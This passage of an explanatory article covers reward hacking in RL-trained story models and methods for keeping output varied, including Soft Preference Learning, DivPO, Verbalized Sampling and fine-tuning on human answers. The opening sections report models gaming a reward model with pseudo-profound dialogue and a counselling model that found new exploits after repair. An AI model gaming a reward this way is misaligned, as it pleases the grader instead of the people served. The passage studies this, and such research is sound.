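| 100 | Social movement | The hero founds an institution that changes the world over several decades |
| 135 | Hidden heroism | A stranger reveals that the hero's harmful act secretly saved many lives |

Most of these patterns imitate depth or importance. Early on, individual lines of dialogue sound profound, and by step 85 the setting and characters exist only to deliver a message. The steps don't give an exact history of the hacking, because a pattern may appear well before GLM 5.2 describes it. Each penalty also changes the later stories, and the rule against duplicates forces later entries to differ from earlier ones.

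Some of the 15 penalties concern plain errors, such as garbled text or a character whose name changes halfway through. Others, such as those for allegory and twists, are matters of taste. Allegory is an old and respectable form, and the Reddit readers behind the reward model often favoured stories with a twist. GLM 5.2 proposed penalties for length at steps 25, 30 and 45, perhaps partly because its instructions gave excessive length as a typical example of reward hacking.

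### Whether the penalties improved the stories

With the penalties, the model peaked at 62.1 on the benchmark and finished at 60.5, compared with 54.8 without them. GLM 5.2 judged the benchmark and had also listed the patterns that training discouraged. No human readers compared the stories, so the higher scores can't show that the writing improved for anyone other than GLM 5.2.

Baldo and colleagues recognised this problem in a parallel experiment on mental-health counselling. They had two other models grade the same conversations, and both sets of grades also showed the gain. They didn't repeat this check for fiction.

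The evidence that reward hacking occurred is stronger than the evidence that the penalties fixed it. GLM 5.2 wasn't used to train the model that had no penalties, so the benchmark was a separate check on that run. Another piece of evidence, the count of the word "galactic", requires no judgement.

The reward model and the benchmark ranked the two runs in opposite order. Late in training, the reward model's average score was 12.19 without the penalties and 10.93 with them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that readers would choose a story from the run without penalties about 78 per cent of the time. Having readers compare the stories blind would show which ranking was closer to human taste.

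In the counselling experiment, the researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs that taught it to score the known exploits lower, then used it to train a new counselling model. The new model also learned to hack the reward, mostly in different ways. The old and new reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs (78.5 and 78.6 per cent), so accuracy could not be used to predict how either would fail.

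### Separate weights for spread and familiarity

Even a reward that nobody could hack would score one story at a time, so it would give a model no reason to write different stories. The second group of experiments tries to supply that reason. Slocum and colleagues do so by splitting the KL penalty into its two parts:

KL(π, π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

The entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures spread, and the cross-entropy, H(π, π₀) = −Σ π(y) log π₀(y), measures how unlikely the model's texts are under the reference model. Soft Preference Learning gives each its own weight and maximises the average over the model's stories of r(y), plus two further terms:

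average r(y) + α H(π) − β H(π, π₀)

Here α is the weight on entropy, not the typicality bias that the same letter stood for earlier. Ordinary RLHF is the special case in which α equals β. If s is the share of raters who prefer a story, the best policy gives the story a probability proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/α) × s^(1/α)

Raising α therefore weakens the exaggeration of majority taste. It also weakens the influence of the reference model, as these figures for a β of 0.1 show. The two middle columns assume that both stories are equally likely under the reference model:

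| α | Majority story after an 80–20 vote | Majority story after a 55–45 vote | Reference odds of a million to one become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 99.9999% | 88% | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 73% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 60% | 16 to 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 55% | 4 to 1 |

The last column suggests why more variety can lower quality. Garbled text is unlikely because of the reference model, but garbled texts vastly outnumber good stories. If each garbled text is only slightly less likely than a good story, together they can take up much of the probability. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell when α was large, though noisy preference labels may also contribute.

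They compared Soft Preference Learning with the usual remedy for lost variety, raising the temperature of a DPO-trained model. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, so mistakes accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, only about 13 per cent of 200-token stories will contain no mistake. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole texts, which keeps the best texts the most likely.

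The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of quality with three of variety. Their method offered a better trade-off than temperature alone on all nine pairings, and on six of the nine it beat every sampling method they tried.

These results don't show that stories improved. One quality measure was the score from a reward model trained on the same preference data, and another was closeness to the reference model, which is part of the training objective. The third was an AI judge's assessment of responses to requests mostly about programming and business. Two of the measures of variety also relied on AI judges.

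The printed stories about a doctor and a relative give a small example of the drawbacks. The doctors now have different names and relatives, but one of the two samples has three sentences when the prompt asked for two, and it gives "pleading eyes" to a sister who is unconscious.

Another weakness of entropy is that it ignores content, as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, a paper on problem-solving. Sixteen copies of the swimming story that differ only in the seal's name count as 16 different texts, while eight identical copies of the swimming story and eight of the sandwich story count as two. They therefore add a term that penalises a model for concentrating on similar answers.

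### Training pairs that favour rare answers

Developers can also keep the same objective and change which pairs the model learns from. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DivPO, which scores several answers to one prompt with a reward model. The preferred answer is the most unusual of those scoring above a threshold, and the rejected answer is the least unusual of the poor ones. Developers then train the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

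Suppose a model writes eight bear stories and the threshold is 1.5. Four competent seal stories score about 2, and a crab story scores 1.6. Two weak seal stories and a weak whale story score below 1. A standard method would select the top-scoring seal story as the preferred example, while DivPO selects the crab story and rejects one of the weak seal stories. This trains the model to favour uncommon ideas when they are done well over common ideas done badly.

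In the example, the preferred story scores 0.4 points lower in quality than the best one. The threshold limits this loss, but only as the reward model measures it. If the reward model overrates pseudo-profound dialogue, a rare story full of it can pass the threshold and become the preferred story. A test that used the same reward model to measure quality would miss the problem.

Chung and colleagues (2025) change how much each labelled pair counts in training. Song (2026) describes their method in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* as reweighting the objective to favour unique answers, and Li and colleagues describe deviation terms added to DPO. A preferred crab story that differs greatly from the other answers to the prompt can influence training more than another preferred seal story. Unlike DivPO, this approach can keep every labelled pair. But it can't add ideas missing from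 the data, and it can amplify a mistaken label that favours an unusual story.

*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) trains for creativity more directly, by rewarding novelty and surprise as well as quality. It measures surprise by perplexity, which is high when a text is unlikely under a reference model. Rewarding surprise works against typicality bias, the preference of raters for familiar text. But a random string of words will usually have higher perplexity than an original image, so the method relies on a separate reward model to measure quality.

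Its data, called MuCE, comes from researchers who study human creativity. The developers used a statistical model to find the most informative raters and dropped the others. This removes careless ratings. It could also remove raters with consistent but unusual tastes, because their scores provide little information about the standard the rest share.

The project's developers also trained other versions of the same Llama model on the same data, using supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) uses these versions to separate the effect of the creativity objective from that of the data. Asking human readers to compare stories from each version would show whether rewarding surprise makes stories better or only less predictable.

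### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* changes the prompt and leaves the trained model unchanged. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In the paper's example, five separate requests for one joke all produced the same joke, about a coffee that tells the police it was mugged. The new prompt produced five different jokes.

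The researchers argue that each kind of prompt has its own most typical response. The most typical response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while for a request for a list of jokes with probabilities, it is a list that resembles the range of jokes in the original training data. In creative writing, they report that asking for a list with probabilities produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct prompting, and human evaluation scores that were 25.7 per cent higher. It also recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. If they are right, much of the narrowing after training is a default that a prompt can change.

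The comparison with direct prompting doesn't show that the probabilities matter, since asking for five jokes without them might work as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested this with simple questions that have many answers. Giving up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities when asked for an ordinary list and 77.6 per cent with the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 per cent. These weren't creative tasks, but the results suggest that most of the benefit may come from asking for several answers.

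The researchers also found that answers got worse when they asked for too many at once, so they usually asked for about five. A list helps a person who reads all of it more than it helps a large group of users. If the model wrote the same five bear stories for a thousand users, they would have only five stories between them.

### Going back to the base model

Base models write more varied text than finished assistants, so some researchers try to combine the two. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) trained models to insert a marker that starts a passage of freer writing, like a base model's, while the rest of the text keeps the assistant's polish. Human annotators rated the results more creative than the ordinary assistant's in 70.3 per cent of cases, and the researchers report no loss of quality.

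This is better evidence than a reward model's score, because people made the comparison. But a creativity rating doesn't measure overall quality, and readers may call a story creative because it is strange. The reader studies suggest asking people separately which story they would rather read.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a different way to use the base model. The researchers first train it further on creative writing. The resulting model can't follow instructions, so they calculate the difference between the original assistant's weights and its base model's, and use a setting from 0 to 1 to control how much of that difference to add. They then apply reinforcement learning. A lower setting should preserve more of the effect of the creative writing, while a higher one should make the model follow instructions better. The approach fits the finding that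 much of the variety disappears during supervised fine-tuning, before preference learning begins.

### Matching the variety of human answers

Most of these methods treat more variety as better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* instead compares the variety in a model's answers with that of the people it should resemble. It uses the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's stories are about a seal and 20 per cent are about a crab. The chance that two of its stories share an animal is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If human writers divide evenly between the two animals, their collision probability is 0.50, and the model's collision ratio is 0.68 / 0.50 = 1.36. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means too much.

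The researchers fine-tuned four small models on answers from three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10 per cent of the human level on every survey. Training on smaller datasets could widen the gap. One model that started near 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before it came back down.

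They repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems, comparing the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches. Two models started with too much variety and two with too little, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

Nobody has shown that the result holds for fiction. The researchers prove that the gap between a model's collision probability and the human one is at most the square root of the KL divergence between their distributions. This bound can be useful for short survey answers. But if the divergence averages 0.01 per token, it adds up to 3 over a 300-token story, and the bound is about 1.7. That is uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

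The method also copies whatever quality its examples have. An opinion survey has no better or worse answers, so the survey experiment couldn't measure a loss of quality. A model that matched the full range of amateur stories would write weak ones as often as the amateurs do. Using only good stories would help, but someone would have to choose them, which again raises the question of whose taste to follow.

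### Different targets for one prompt

These methods would lead to different models even if each worked perfectly. Suppose that 80 per cent of readers prefer the swimming story to the sandwich story and that both are good enough to publish. The base model writes the swimming story 60 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent of human writers would choose it. This is what each method aims for, with β at 0.1:

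| Method | Share of swimming stories | Evidence about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF or DPO | more than 99.99% | Depends on the reward |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 81% | Falls at high α, according to automatic measures |
| DivPO | 50% | Requires a minimum score from a reward model |
| Asking for answers with probabilities | about 60% | Higher human evaluation scores, but worse answers in long lists |
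| Fine-tuning on human answers | 30% | Not tested on fiction |

Soft Preference Learning follows readers' votes, with a slight pull towards the reference model. DivPO is meant to make all good answers about equally likely, regardless of how many readers prefer each one. Prompting for several answers is meant to recover the base model's range. Fine-tuning follows what people write, which may differ from what they like to read. A study that reports greater variety should therefore name its target, since moving closer to one of these targets can mean moving further from another.

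How much quality is lost by keeping variety also depends on how many stories each reader sees. Suppose one model always writes the same story, which 60 per cent of readers like. Another writes varied stories, and each reader has an independent 30 per cent chance of liking each one. If each reader gets one story, the first model pleases twice as many readers. If each reader gets ten, the first still pleases 60 per cent, while the second gives 97 per cent at least one story they like.

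Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. More varied models did worse on a single attempt, but on the hardest problems they overtook ordinary DPO when given many attempts. A program can pick out the correct attempt in mathematics, but a reader has to choose among ten bear stories, and none of the automatic measures includes the effort of reading nine stories to find a good tenth.
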